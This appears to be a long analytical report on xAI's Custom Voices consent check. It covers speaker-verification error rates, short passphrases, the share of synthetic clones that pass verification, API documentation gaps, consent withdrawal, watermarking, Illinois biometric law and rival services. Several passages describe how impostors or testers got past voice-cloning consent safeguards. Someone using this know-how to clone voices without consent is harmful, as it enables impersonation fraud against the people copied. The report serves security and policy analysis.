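Attempts by one person are not really independent, because they involve the same two voices each time. In *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (Kato, 2026), a study of 1,168 Japanese voice actors, many of the actors' embeddings lay close together, which made some people much easier to confuse than others. In an extreme case, one impostor in 100 would sound so much like the target that they always passed, and the other 99 never would. The average false acceptance rate would still be 1%, but an impostor would be no more likely to succeed in 30 attempts than in one. If each impostor's chance stays the same from one attempt to the next, the chance of at least one success in 30 attempts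 lies between 1% and 26%. It could be higher if people change their approach after a refusal.

### How accurate leading systems are

Speaker verification is now very accurate on the standard test, which uses VoxCeleb1, a collection of more than 100,000 clips of 1,251 celebrities from YouTube videos. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) gives equal error rates on the collection's original list of test pairs of 8.8% for an early statistical method and 0.8% for ECAPA-TDNN, a neural network that many researchers still use. Li, Cheng and Li (2025), in *Enhancing Speaker Verification with w2v-BERT 2.0 and Knowledge Distillation guided Structured Pruning*, reached 0.12%, or about one error in 800 pairs. They started from a model already trained on 4.5 million hours of speech in 143 languages. Their error rate was higher on other tests, at 0.55% on a harder list from VoxCeleb1 and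 4.67% on CN-Celeb, a collection of Chinese speech.

Accuracy falls further when the two clips differ in more than their words. *OpenSVBench* (Shangguan, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested 18 public systems on 9.15 million pairs of clips in 11 types of situation, including distant microphones, background noise and speakers who had aged between recordings. The best system, which uses the same underlying speech model and training collections as Li and colleagues' system, had an average equal error rate of 9.96%. The best system in *Xi+* (2025) had a similar rate, 11.7%, on a 2024 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

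These averages probably overstate the errors xAI would see. A genuine user of the console is likely to record both clips within a few minutes, in the same room and on the same microphone, which would remove many of the differences that caused errors in these tests.

The person could still speak differently in the two recordings, however. The strongest systems in OpenSVBench had an equal error rate of around 26–27% when the genre of speech changed between clips, and 20–22% on tests of accents and dialects. Kato describes an experiment by Yamamoto and colleagues in which ten voice actors performed the same text as five different characters. ECAPA-TDNN had an equal error rate of 2.60% when both clips were in the same style and 25.10% when the styles differed.

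This could affect some of the customers xAI wants to attract, since the company suggests using Custom Voices for game characters. An actor might read the passphrase in an ordinary voice and then record the reference in a witch's cackle. The software might refuse to clone the voice even though it is the actor's own. xAI could reduce such refusals by loosening the threshold for everyone, but that would also let more impostors through. Asking the actor to read the passphrase in character would be safer.

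### Why a short passphrase matters

The reference recording can last up to 120 seconds, but reading "My voice is my key" takes only about two. A clip that short contains few of the sounds a person makes, so the embedding depends heavily on which words were spoken. *FineSpeaker* compares eight systems, including its own, on clips of several lengths. The table shows the range of their equal error rates on the two VoxCeleb1 lists.

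| Clip length | Original list | Harder list |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.57–1.54% | 1.46–2.54% |
| 2 seconds | 1.62–3.48% | 3.01–6.04% |
| 1 second | 3.84–7.41% | 6.39–11.22% |
| 0.5 seconds | 9.12–18.61% | 12.67–21.58% |

On the original list, cutting clips to two seconds roughly doubled or tripled the error rate for most of the systems. With clips that short, and with the threshold set so that both kinds of error are equally common, the software would accept between 16 and 35 of every 1,000 impostors and refuse the same share of genuine users. This is still useful protection, but the error rate is far above the 0.12% that Li and colleagues achieved with full clips.

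A long reference recording does not fully make up for a short phrase. Jung and colleagues paired five-second clips with one-second clips to imitate systems that store a longer recording and then ask for a short phrase. Three standard networks had equal error rates of 3.9% to 4.8% on the original list, compared with about 1% on full clips. Including short clips in training lowered the range to about 3.3–3.7%. xAI's reference recordings are much longer than five seconds, which should help somewhat, but the passphrase clip is still the weaker of the two recordings.

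Training data also makes a large difference. In *Investigation of Zero-shot Text-to-Speech Models for Enhancing Short-Utterance Speaker Verification*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a version of ECAPA-TDNN on a relatively small collection. Its equal error rate was 5.39% at two seconds and 12.82% at one second. The version in *FineSpeaker*, trained on a larger collection, had rates of 2.88% and 7.41%. Systems also make more errors on unfamiliar speech. Across Shangguan and colleagues' 18 systems, the average error rate on three-second clips was 4.7% for VoxCeleb and 15.6% for CN-Celeb.

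The choice of words may matter as well as the length. Zhao and colleagues used a speech generator to extend two-second clips into longer passages and compared the embeddings of the results. The equal error rate was 13.73% when the generated text used only seven different speech sounds, 9.64% with 16, and 8.63% with all 42 in their inventory. The speech was synthetic, so this is only indirect evidence about people reading aloud. But "My voice is my key" contains just nine different sounds, and a more varied phrase would probably give the software more to compare.

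xAI could address both problems with a longer phrase. The spoken consent statement discussed in the previous section, with random words at the end, would give the speaker comparison about five times as much speech.

### How often cloned speech passes

All of these error rates are for what security specialists call zero-effort impostors, people who submit their own voice without trying to sound like the target. They do not cover impostors who submit a synthetic copy of the target's voice.

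In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used three cloning systems to copy the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers, half of them women. They produced 20 minutes of synthetic speech per speaker with each system and scored it with ECAPA-TDNN, at a threshold meant to let through only 1 in 10,000 ordinary impostors. ECAPA-TDNN accepted 43.1% of the clips from one cloning system, 56.2% from another and 82.7% from the third.

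A false acceptance rate of 0.01% was therefore almost useless for predicting how the software would handle clones. Hong and colleagues write in their abstract that cloning can bypass commercial systems, but their experiment used only one model, which they trained themselves on mainly English speech. A commercial product trained on more Mandarin might do better, and xAI's software might do better or worse.

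Kato's results support the same conclusion. With a general-purpose network trained on English, 32% of one system's clones of the voice actors scored below the threshold for a match, so about 68% reached it. Kato attributes the misses to a general difference between real and synthetic speech that lowers the clones' scores. That difference gives some protection, but not enough to rely on.

In *When Fine-Tuning is Not Enough* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), every clone of 12 speakers scored above 0.70 on another speaker-verification model. This is weaker evidence because Hu and colleagues used the score to check the quality of their clones, not to test security, and a score of 0.70 may mean something quite different on another model.

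Raising the threshold enough to exclude nearly all the clones from the most successful system would also exclude many real people. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, the clones' average scores were 0.558, 0.598 and 0.679, while genuine pairs typically score between 0.6 and 0.8.

This overlap is unsurprising because developers train speaker-verification networks to tell people apart, and they train cloning systems to reproduce the qualities that distinguish one person from another. A good clone should therefore get a high score. Distinguishing human speech from machine-generated speech requires a synthetic-speech detector.

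This means that if synthetic speech in the right voice got through xAI's passphrase check, the second step, the speaker comparison, might well accept it too. xAI may have trained its network to give clones low scores, but it has not said so.

### What the US government's guidelines say about voice

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set requirements for how people prove who they are when using US government services online. They allow fingerprints, faces and irises under certain conditions, but state that "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used."

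The guidelines do not give a separate reason for excluding voice. The likely reason is concern about recordings and synthetic speech, since the exclusion appears among the rules on presentation attacks, in which someone shows a sensor a copy of another person's biometric feature. NIST also lists reasons for caution about biometrics in general. Biometric features are not secrets, because other people can often obtain them online or without consent. The false match rate, NIST's name for the false acceptance rate, does not account for active impersonation.

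xAI does not have to follow these rules for Custom Voices. NIST wrote them for logging in to accounts, where a wrong decision could expose tax or medical records, and the exclusion of voice does not mean that a voice comparison has no value elsewhere. The numbers NIST sets for other biometrics are still a helpful yardstick:

- The false match rate must be 1 in 10,000 or better for every demographic group, and the false rejection rate should be below 5%. An average can hide large differences between groups. Kato found a fourfold gap between men and women with the general-purpose network, which disappeared with a network trained on Japanese voice actors.

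- In tests with fake samples, the system should accept fewer than 7%. Hong and colleagues' figures of 43.1% to 82.7% are far above that, although their verification model had no separate detector to help it.

- A system may allow five failed attempts in a row, or ten if it has adequate defences against fake samples. It must then impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt, and after 50 failures (or 100 with those defences) it must stop accepting the biometric.

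The limit on attempts works because the false match rate is so low. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, an ordinary impostor with 50 independent attempts would have about a 0.5% chance of succeeding at least once. At a rate of 1%, that chance would be about 39%.

### The same voice, but whose?

Even an error-free speaker comparison would show only that the passphrase clip and the reference recording, both supplied by the user, contain the same voice. To conclude that the voice is, say, Maria Lopez's, xAI would need something it already knew was connected to her, such as an earlier recording from a trusted source.

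A match also can't show that the source is human. Two clips of the same synthetic voice should get a high score too, and the comparison can't reveal that they are synthetic.

NIST's overview of the guidelines (2025) separates identity proofing, which establishes who someone is, from authentication, which checks that a returning user is the person who enrolled. xAI's comparison does neither, because it uses no earlier record of the user.

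xAI does not need a name to enforce the rule that people may clone only their own voices. If a user called Maria Lopez signs up as "Jane Doe", reads the phrase and records herself, xAI makes a clone of the voice of the person at the microphone, which is what the rule permits. The check does its job without xAI knowing who she is.

The missing name matters more in a dispute. Kato describes a company that licenses one actor's voice and clones it with consent, but is then sued by another actor who happens to sound similar. If the company had used Custom Voices and xAI had kept the passphrase clip, the clip would help show that somebody was present and read the phrase. The company would still have to show who that person was, perhaps with a contract or the licensed actor's testimony.

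xAI could look for an independent record by comparing each new voice with a library of known ones, but a large library creates many opportunities for false matches. With the general-purpose network, Kato found that about half the clones of people outside the group of actors matched at least one actor in it. If the software compared each clone with all 1,168 actors and the comparisons were independent, a false match rate of only about 0.06% per comparison would be enough to produce that result. A network trained on voice actors reduced such wrongful matches to between 1.5% and 10%.

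Human reviewers might not do better. Kato cites a preliminary study in which Hayashi and colleagues tested 798 regular viewers of an online performer. When the viewers heard the performer's voice paired with someone else's, 56% judged that both voices belonged to the same person, although Kato's software easily told the voices apart. The study used one performer and one trial per condition, so it is weak evidence about trained reviewers.

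Speaker verification is strongest against zero-effort impostors, so the speaker comparison is most useful against someone like the manager who reads the phrase in their own voice and submits a colleague's recorded talk. Results from two-second clips suggest that a good system would stop roughly 97 or 98 such managers in 100 at the equal error threshold, and more at a stricter one. Those who got through would mostly sound like the colleague, so a sibling would probably have a better chance than a stranger.

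## Clones made through the API, and use of a voice after it is made

The error rates in the last two sections matter only if the check runs. xAI says it runs in the console. For the Enterprise API, xAI's announcement and its developer documentation describe different procedures.

### The announcement and the documentation

xAI's announcement promises both steps for "every custom voice", but on the Enterprise API route xAI's documentation requires only an audio file. The other eight fields in the request are optional labels such as name, accent and tone, and none of them has room for a passphrase clip.

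| | Announcement | Documentation of the Enterprise API route |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer supplies | A spoken passphrase and a recording made in the console | One audio file |
| Existing recordings | Not allowed | No rule against them |
| Speaker check | Both steps, for every clone | None mentioned |

This is unlikely to be an editing slip. The 1 May version of the documentation, a copy that the website Tech Dev Notes saved on 28 June and the current text of 15 October all describe the route the same way. A separate reference for programmers, xAI's *Voice*, last updated on 29 September, does too.

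The missing passphrase proves little by itself, because the documentation doesn't mention the check for the console either. The request is better evidence, because it includes only one recording and the speaker comparison needs two. xAI's listed reasons for a failed request also include a file longer than 120 seconds and the lack of an Enterprise contract, but not a failed voice match. An API can require a second recording. To clone a voice from audio, OpenAI's *Create voice* requires the ID of a consent recording along with the sample.

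Both documents could still be accurate if the check happens elsewhere. xAI's staff switch on the route for each customer, and they might have speakers read the passphrase during set-up, then compare later uploads with those recordings. But developers would need to know about such a step, so the documentation would probably mention it.

Another possibility is that xAI relies on its contracts with Enterprise customers instead of the check, since it deals with them directly and can hold them to their promises. An audiobook publisher with signed releases from its narrators might reasonably object to calling each of them back to read a phrase. If so, xAI made a defensible business decision, but its statement about "every custom voice" is wrong.

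Alternatively, the announcement may describe only the console, where it tells readers to record themselves, and may have been written without the API in mind. This seems the most likely explanation because it requires no undocumented procedure. It would also be consistent with xAI relying on a contract instead of the check for Enterprise customers. Neither document settles the question. Enterprise customers presumably know the answer, but they may not feel free to discuss it because xAI's current terms for business customers treat "performance information relating to the Services" as confidential.

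Whether the API route has a check matters most when an Enterprise customer serves the public. xAI's terms let customers build its services into their own products, and create no direct contract between xAI and those products' users. If such a product offered voice cloning and the API route had no check, the only safeguards would be the customer's own. xAI requires these customers to impose rules at least as protective as its own, but rules alone would not reveal when a user had cloned someone else's voice.

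xAI would also have trouble telling one of those users from another. In xAI's *Security*, a page of answers for developers, it offers a label that customers can attach to each request so that xAI can trace a violation to a particular user. The services listed as accepting the label handle text conversations and batch jobs, and the voice APIs are not among them.

### People who have already lost their voice

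xAI advertises Custom Voices for people who have already lost their speech and, as noted earlier, can't read the passphrase. Its rule against existing recordings is a second obstacle, because old recordings are the only material from which anyone could rebuild their voice.

Voice banking, or recording the voice in advance, avoids the conflict. A person with a disease that gradually destroys speech could read the phrase and make the clone soon after diagnosis, while their voice still sounds like them. Waiting could cause problems because slurred speech is harder to transcribe, and a passphrase read in an impaired voice might not match a reference recording made when they were healthier.

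A banked clone is also hard to replace if somebody deletes it by mistake, because its owner can't go through the check again. Customers can download the reference recording as a backup, according to the documentation, but the same rule against old recordings would apply if they used it in the console. xAI can also close an account on 30 days' notice under its business terms. A person who depends on the clone for everyday speech would be wise to keep a copy of the recording outside xAI and have a second supplier in mind.

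Voice banking doesn't help people who lose their speech suddenly, for example through a stroke or emergency surgery. The Enterprise API might help them, perhaps through a company that makes communication devices, if it accepts old recordings. That would explain the advertisement, but it would also mean that xAI makes an unannounced exception to its ban on pre-existing recordings.

A documented exception would be safer than an undocumented one. The patient could consent by typing or using an eye-tracking device, a clinician could confirm the patient's identity, and xAI's staff could review the old recording. This would take far longer than two minutes, but there would probably be few enough cases to handle individually.

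### Control of the finished voice

xAI attaches each clone to the customer's team, the group of people who share an account. Other teams can't see or use it. xAI invites customers who need more than the usual 30 voices to ask. Within the team, a program can use the clone by including its eight-character ID in a request, exactly as it would use one of xAI's built-in voices.

xAI describes one check, which happens before it creates the clone. The documentation mentions no further check when someone on the team later uses the voice, whatever the text. A team could use a clone of a receptionist's voice, made for telephone greetings, to read out a political advertisement the following year without asking the receptionist again.

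Deleting a clone removes the voice and the reference recording from xAI's service, and later requests for that voice fail. Deletion does not affect speech the team has already generated or any copy of the reference recording that a team member has downloaded. Under xAI's terms, the customer owns the generated speech "in perpetuity" as far as xAI is concerned.

What happens to the passphrase clip is less clear. Under its terms, xAI by default deletes customers' content within 30 days of the session in which they submitted it, with exceptions for safety, legal duties and periods stated in the documentation. The reference recording presumably falls under an exception, because the team can download it for as long as the voice exists. xAI does not say the same of the passphrase clip. If the default applies to the clip, the best evidence that the speaker took part could be gone within a month,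 long before most disputes would begin.

xAI's privacy terms raise a further difficulty. In xAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026), customers agree to send personal data only through services with zero data retention, a setting under which xAI keeps nothing after it has processed a request. On its page about the voice APIs, xAI (2026) likewise writes that under this setting it never stores audio. A recording of an identifiable employee is almost certainly personal data, yet Custom Voices has to store something to keep a voice available. xAI's list of features that stop working under zero data retention does not include Custom Voices, and the company has not explained how the two fit together. Read literally, the terms may leave a customer with no permitted way to clone an employee's voice.

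### When the speaker wants to stop

Social Media Today asked at launch what happens to an employee's cloned voice after the employee leaves. Under xAI's published arrangements, the employer keeps it. The team holds the account, and the documentation describes no way for the speaker to suspend or delete a clone. An employee who belonged to the team would normally lose access on their last day of work, when they might most want it.

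The former employee could write to xAI, but under the data processing addendum xAI forwards such requests to the customer and tells the person to contact the customer. This is common practice for companies that process data on behalf of others, but it helps little if the customer won't cooperate. The former employee also can't enforce xAI's contract, because its terms give no rights to outsiders other than xAI's affiliates.

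An employer that keeps using a voice after the speaker has validly withdrawn consent might still break its contract with xAI. Under xAI's October terms, customers now promise "on a continuing basis" that they have, and will maintain, the consents they need, although they promise that they have them only "to the best of" their knowledge. Under the terms of 12 May, customers guaranteed outright that they had obtained the required consents, but did not promise that consent would last.

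Whether a speaker can withdraw consent depends on the law where they live and on what they signed. Someone who sold a permanent licence to their voice may have no right to withdraw it, while someone who only read a phrase for a manager has a much stronger argument that they agreed to nothing permanent. The most useful protection is therefore a written agreement, made before the recording, that states the permitted uses, an end date and who will delete the clone.

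xAI could build some of this into the product. The private message to the speaker suggested earlier, as a defence against pressure, could also contain a permanent link for switching off the voice. Or a clone could expire after a year unless the speaker read a new phrase. Expiry would protect people who had forgotten about an old recording, but it would annoy companies whose products depend on the voice, and xAI would have to exempt people who had since lost their speech. A link would be less disruptive, although a company that had paid for a long licence would want some assurance that the speaker couldn't end it on a whim.

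### Rules against impersonation

Once a clone exists, xAI relies mainly on rules about its use. Its acceptable use policy, in force since 14 August, treats deceptive impersonation as a violation of a person's privacy or right of publicity (the right to control commercial use of one's identity). The policy also prohibits portraying someone in a false light and fabricating endorsements. These rules apply whether or not the speaker agreed to the clone, so they cover an employer who clones an employee's voice with consent and then makes the employee appear to say something damaging.

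The policy also requires customers to be transparent about their use of AI, and the business terms forbid them from misrepresenting xAI's output as human-made. A support line that told callers they were talking to a person would break those terms.

The May terms barred customers from violating people's right "to control the use of their name, likeness, image, and voice" and from impersonating third parties. By October, xAI had dropped that list, and it now refers customers to its acceptable use policy. The change probably makes little practical difference, because the policy covers impersonation and publicity rights, but the current rules no longer explicitly protect a person's voice.

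Besides closing an account, xAI can block particular requests and seek damages. It usually caps a customer's liability at 12 months of fees, but the cap does not apply to breaches of the acceptable use policy. Customers must also cover xAI's losses if someone sues over privacy or publicity rights. These terms give an established company strong reasons to comply, but they would do little to deter a fraudster who uses a false name and a stolen payment card.

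### Whether the audio carries a watermark

An audio watermark is a signal in the sound that people can't hear but software can detect. It would not stop anyone from misusing a clone, but it could show afterwards that the speech was synthetic and, depending on the design, whose system produced it.

xAI's policy forbids customers to strip out "embedded provenance metadata or watermarks". That suggests that some of its output contains them, but the policy covers images and video as well as speech, and none of xAI's documents on the voice APIs mentions a watermark. OpenAI is more explicit: in OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT Images*, it states that supported audio from its products contains an inaudible watermark.

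California law may require xAI to mark its audio. Since 2 August 2026, large providers have had to put hidden disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio, and offer the public a free detection tool, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The law applies to providers whose generative AI system is publicly accessible in California and has more than a million monthly visitors or users, as TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* explains. Grok as a whole surely has that many, though xAI might argue that its voice APIs are a separate system with fewer users. Legislators are already considering changes to the law.

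Whether the disclosure is metadata or a watermark matters for voice fraud. Metadata is attached to the audio file, and a phone call transmits only the sound, so the metadata never reaches the person who answers. A watermark in the audio might survive the call, but someone would have to record the call and run the right detector on it, so a watermark would be more useful to investigators than to the person who answered.

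### Why Illinois is excluded

Custom Voices has been unavailable in Illinois since launch. xAI has not said why, but the likely reason is the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which regulates how companies collect and keep fingerprints, face scans and voiceprints.

According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, a company must give written notice and obtain a written release before it collects a voiceprint, and it must publish a policy on how long it keeps the data. The notice must state the purpose and period of use. Another law firm, Epstein Becker Green, says the company must destroy the data once it has served that purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. With one violation for each of 10,000 speakers, damages would total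 between $10 million and $50 million.

A voiceprint comes from analysing the features that distinguish one speaker from another, so an ordinary recording is not a voiceprint. Software computes a speaker embedding in roughly this way. The speaker comparison, which xAI added to protect people, may therefore be the part of Custom Voices most clearly open to a BIPA claim.

xAI could reply that it compares two clips without asking whose voice they contain. A recent ruling makes that defence look weaker. In *Delgado v. Meta Platforms*, an Illinois Facebook user accused Meta of collecting her voiceprint through audio features on Facebook and Messenger. Meta argued that it held only recordings and had never used them to identify her. Judge Susan Illston, of the federal court in California, refused to end the case, reasoning that what matters is whether Meta could have used the data that way: "BIPA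 applies if it could." The judge also rejected Meta's argument that a voiceprint exists only if the user has formally enrolled.

xAI connects each clone to a customer account, so a court that followed this reasoning might well find that it could identify many speakers. But the ruling only allows the claim to continue. It does not establish that Meta broke the law, and the judge declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint.

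In a second case, *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI*, filed in December 2025, an Illinois woman alleges that an AI meeting assistant made voiceprints of everyone in a meeting, including people who had no account and had never agreed to its terms. Custom Voices could raise the same issue even when its check works perfectly. When the manager in the earlier example submits a colleague's talk, the software has to compute an embedding of the colleague's voice to refuse the request, even though the colleague has received no notice and signed nothing.

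xAI's contract offers limited protection against such a claim. Its customers waive the right to join class actions, but a colleague who never accepted the terms has waived nothing.

Texas also requires consent before a company captures biometric identifiers, including voiceprints, for a commercial purpose, yet xAI offers Custom Voices there. Unlike the Illinois law, the Texas law gives individuals no right to sue. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that xAI is avoiding the risk of lawsuits more than the duty to obtain consent. The company could probably meet the Illinois requirements for its own users with a notice, a signed release and a published deletion schedule, but it would be much harder to obtain a release from people whose recordings someone else submits.

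The exclusion may not remove that risk. xAI has not explained how it determines whether a customer is in Illinois, and a customer in another state could submit a recording of an Illinois resident. Whether BIPA would apply might depend on where the important events took place. xAI has also given no reason for keeping the feature out of other countries. Privacy law is a plausible explanation, especially in Europe, but so is a decision to launch in one market first.

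## How the check compares with rivals' and whether it reduces fraud

In March 2025, just over a year before xAI released Custom Voices, most of the cloning services Consumer Reports tested would copy anyone's voice for a user who ticked a box. One of those companies has since introduced a check much like xAI's, and OpenAI and Microsoft also require the speaker to read a statement aloud. xAI's check is therefore less unusual than it would have been in 2025. It may also prevent more fraud, because a person xAI refuses now has fewer other services to use.

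### Six services in 2025

Consumer Reports, a US non-profit that tests consumer products, chose six companies that offered voice cloning free or cheaply: Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. On each service, its researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice from publicly available audio. Brookman (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, told a US Senate subcommittee that they easily succeeded on four. (Justin Brookman heads technology policy at Consumer Reports.)

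Those four were ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify, and all of them relied on self-certification.

Descript and Resemble AI did more. Descript asked the speaker to record a consent statement, and Resemble AI asked for a recording made in real time. NBC Miami called Descript's safeguard "somewhat effective" and reported that Consumer Reports easily got past Resemble AI's. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reported that Descript's check was also easy to bypass. Both descriptions could be fair, because the strength of Descript's check depended partly on whether an impostor could get a clone from a less careful company.

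The Resemble AI result shows that a service can require live recording and still accept audio that isn't live. This matters for xAI's promise that customers can't clone a voice from an existing recording. xAI's check requires more, but a correct transcript doesn't prove that the speaker is live either.

Consumer Reports used one person's voice and measured no error rates, so its test shows which companies had a barrier but not how often those barriers worked. It also picked companies with a range of practices rather than surveying the whole market. Its result agrees with an earlier one from the news outlet Proof, which examined eight cloning platforms in 2024 and found that most made little or no attempt to confirm consent.

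Consumer Reports also found that Descript, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify required only a customer's name, email address or both. It recommended that companies collect credit card details as well, so they could trace fraudulent audio to a user. It also recommended a unique script for the speaker to read, watermarks, and filters for phrases that scammers commonly use. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* adds that products with minimal safeguards may break existing consumer protection law.

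### Speechify's script and its later check

The Consumer Federation of America, an association of nearly 250 consumer groups, discusses Speechify again in its *Draft Complaint* (2026). Law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, prepared the complaint, which is dated 27 July and addressed to attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

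The students tested Speechify Studio, a website for making voiceovers. Studio showed them a script to read aloud, much as xAI's console shows a passphrase, but it accepted audio whose words did not match the script. Users then had to enter a name and tick a box, but Studio verified neither the name nor what they claimed by ticking the box. The students cloned the voices of a private individual and of Joe Biden.

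The complaint is an advocacy document, and its claims that Speechify acted unfairly and deceptively are allegations. The finding about the script needs much less interpretation, because software that accepts the wrong words even once does not reliably enforce the script.

xAI says that its own software does compare the words with the phrase. But a user who reads the right words would see much the same thing on either system, so Franzen's trial of Custom Voices can't confirm that it does.

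Speechify has since introduced a much stronger check for its developer API. The API used to accept a typed name and email address as proof of consent. Speechify switched that option off for every customer on 23 September 2026, according to its *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*. A developer now requests a phrase for a named speaker, records the speaker reading it, and sends Speechify the recording with the voice sample. Each phrase works once and expires quickly. Speechify checks the words, compares the two voices and keeps the recording as evidence of consent.

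The company gave developers less than its usual 12 months' notice, on the grounds that cloning without checking for agreement is "a safety liability". It does not mention the complaint, so any connection is a guess. Its notices about the change cover only the API and leave unclear whether Studio now checks the script.

According to Speechify's *API*, a notice to developers, the error code for a mismatched speaker existed before Speechify began to enforce it. Some developers had already written software to handle a refusal that Speechify was not yet sending. xAI may well run its speaker comparison exactly as described, but the Speechify case shows that a company can document a check before enforcing it, which is a reason to be cautious about every company's documentation.

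### How the current rules differ

OpenAI requires a consent recording in which the speaker reads a statement that the company publishes in 16 languages. A recording that departs from the script fails. The table compares the three procedures as the companies describe them.

| | xAI console | Speechify API | OpenAI API |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker reads | A short passphrase | A phrase issued on request | A published consent statement |
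| New phrase for each attempt | Not disclosed | Yes | No |
| Words checked | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voices compared | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Existing audio file as the reference | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Speaker's name | Not requested | Typed in by the developer | Not requested |
| Consent recording kept | Not disclosed | Yes | Yes, for reuse |
| Who can clone a voice | US customers outside Illinois | Customers on paid plans | Customers OpenAI approves |

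Of the three statements, OpenAI's informs the speaker best. In the English version, the speaker claims to own the voice and consents to its use "to create a synthetic voice model". At 21 words, it also gives the software about four times as much speech to compare as "My voice is my key". However, it names OpenAI rather than the customer who will control the voice, and its fixed wording does not protect against the use of an old recording of the statement.

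Speechify's single-use phrase protects better against old recordings. The developer also supplies a name, which could help in a dispute, but Speechify doesn't say that it checks the name against an identity document. None of the three companies publishes error rates for its check or mentions a synthetic-speech detector as part of it.

OpenAI also limits cloning from recordings to eligible customers, who must contact its sales team. A salesperson can ask who the customer is and why they want the voice, questions that xAI's console process does not include. However, the restriction also keeps out many harmless users. OpenAI lets all API customers create a voice from a written description, which needs no consent recording because it copies nobody. Customers may not request an imitation of a named person.

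Microsoft requires a recorded statement for its personal voice feature too. The speaker must acknowledge that the customer will create and use the voice, which OpenAI's statement doesn't include. Microsoft also uses the statement to verify that the same person made the other recordings. Google's Gemini API has a hosted feature for copying a speaker's voice too, called *Voice replication*.

ElevenLabs takes a partly different approach. According to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*, the company told Consumer Reports that it screens customers, uses a "voice CAPTCHA" (a CAPTCHA is a test meant to tell people from machines) and blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures. But the researchers had cloned their colleague's voice after ticking a box, so the voice test presumably did not apply to the type of clone they made.

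If an impostor got a politician's voice past both of xAI's steps, checking it against a list of blocked voices could still catch it. But such a list protects only the people on it, and the relatives whom scammers imitate in calls to grandparents are rarely famous enough to be included. xAI's speaker comparison applies to everyone, whatever its accuracy.

A long list would need a strict threshold, as would the library of known voices discussed earlier. With 300 voices on the list and a false match rate of 0.1% per comparison, about 26% of ordinary users would match at least one public figure by accident, assuming the comparisons are independent (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). At a rate of 0.001%, about 0.3% would.

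Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, proposes a neater design in *Voice Cloning with Consent*. The software would generate a sentence of about 20 words that states the speaker's consent and names the cloning model. Hugging Face points out that some systems can copy a voice from a single sentence, so the recording of the consent sentence can also be the reference recording. The cloned voice would then necessarily be the voice that gave consent, and no speaker comparison would be needed.

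xAI could adopt this design, but such a short clip would probably make a poorer clone, and the question of liveness would remain open.

### Senator Hassan's questions

On 16 April 2026, two weeks before the launch of Custom Voices, Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and VEED, which all offer AI voices. In her letter to ElevenLabs, she asked ten questions about how the company prevents scams (Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

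xAI did not receive one of these letters. It was, however, among the AI companies that Hassan and Senator Josh Hawley had asked about their anti-scam measures in December 2025, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. The April questions make a useful test for Custom Voices because they ask about evidence as well as policy. xAI's published material answers some of them:

- Hassan asked whether users must record the audio in real time. xAI says that they must in the console, but its documentation for the Enterprise API route asks only for a file.

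- Hassan asked whether the speaker reads a unique script, and how the company makes sure that the audio is authentic. xAI has not said whether its phrase is unique, and it describes no test of authenticity beyond its two steps.

- Hassan asked how the company stops users from cloning celebrities and politicians. xAI's answer is the same check that applies to everyone else, and it describes no list of blocked voices.

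- Hassan asked whether the company flags phrases that scammers often use. xAI forbids deceptive impersonation, but its voice documentation mentions no check on the text that a clone reads.

- Hassan also asked about watermarks and liability. xAI's voice documents mention no watermark, and its business terms place much of the liability on the customer.

Hassan's most revealing question was how many attempts at cloning without consent ElevenLabs had detected, and how many of those it had caught only after the clone existed. If a company caught 900 attempts before it made the clone and 100 afterwards, at least 10% of the attempts it knew about would have got past the check. The true share could be much higher, since the company would never learn of some successful attempts. xAI could calculate the same figure from its own records without a laboratory test, but it has published no such figure.

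The companies' replies do not appear to be public. ElevenLabs told Axios it has "a comprehensive set of safeguards", including blocks on cloning celebrities and automated and human reviews. The other three companies did not immediately respond, according to Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers*. Marketplace's *Could federal agencies and private firms do more to prevent scams?* (2026) noted in November that the committee's Democrats had since released a broader report on scams. That report may draw on the replies.

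### How much fraud involves cloned voices

Nobody appears to have counted how much fraud involves voice clones. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) reported that the FTC had no specific data on it, and NBC Miami found little research on how often scammers use AI audio. People often cite two larger figures instead.

The first comes from the FBI, which received reports of $893 million in losses to AI-related scams in 2025. The Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026) makes clear that this covers AI scams of all kinds. *The AI Deception Machine* (2026), by Ben Winters, who directs the Consumer Federation of America's work on AI and privacy, puts all losses reported to the FBI that year at $20.87 billion, so AI-related scams made up about 4%. The $893 million probably also leaves out many cases, because people can't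 report that a scam used AI if they never realised it did.

The second is the $3.5 billion that people told the FTC they lost to imposter scams in 2025. In these scams, someone pretends to be a person or organisation that the victim trusts. Many involve no AI, and those that use a synthetic voice often don't need to copy a particular person's. For example, a victim doesn't know what a real tax official sounds like, so a scammer posing as one has no reason to clone a voice, and a check on cloning would make no difference.

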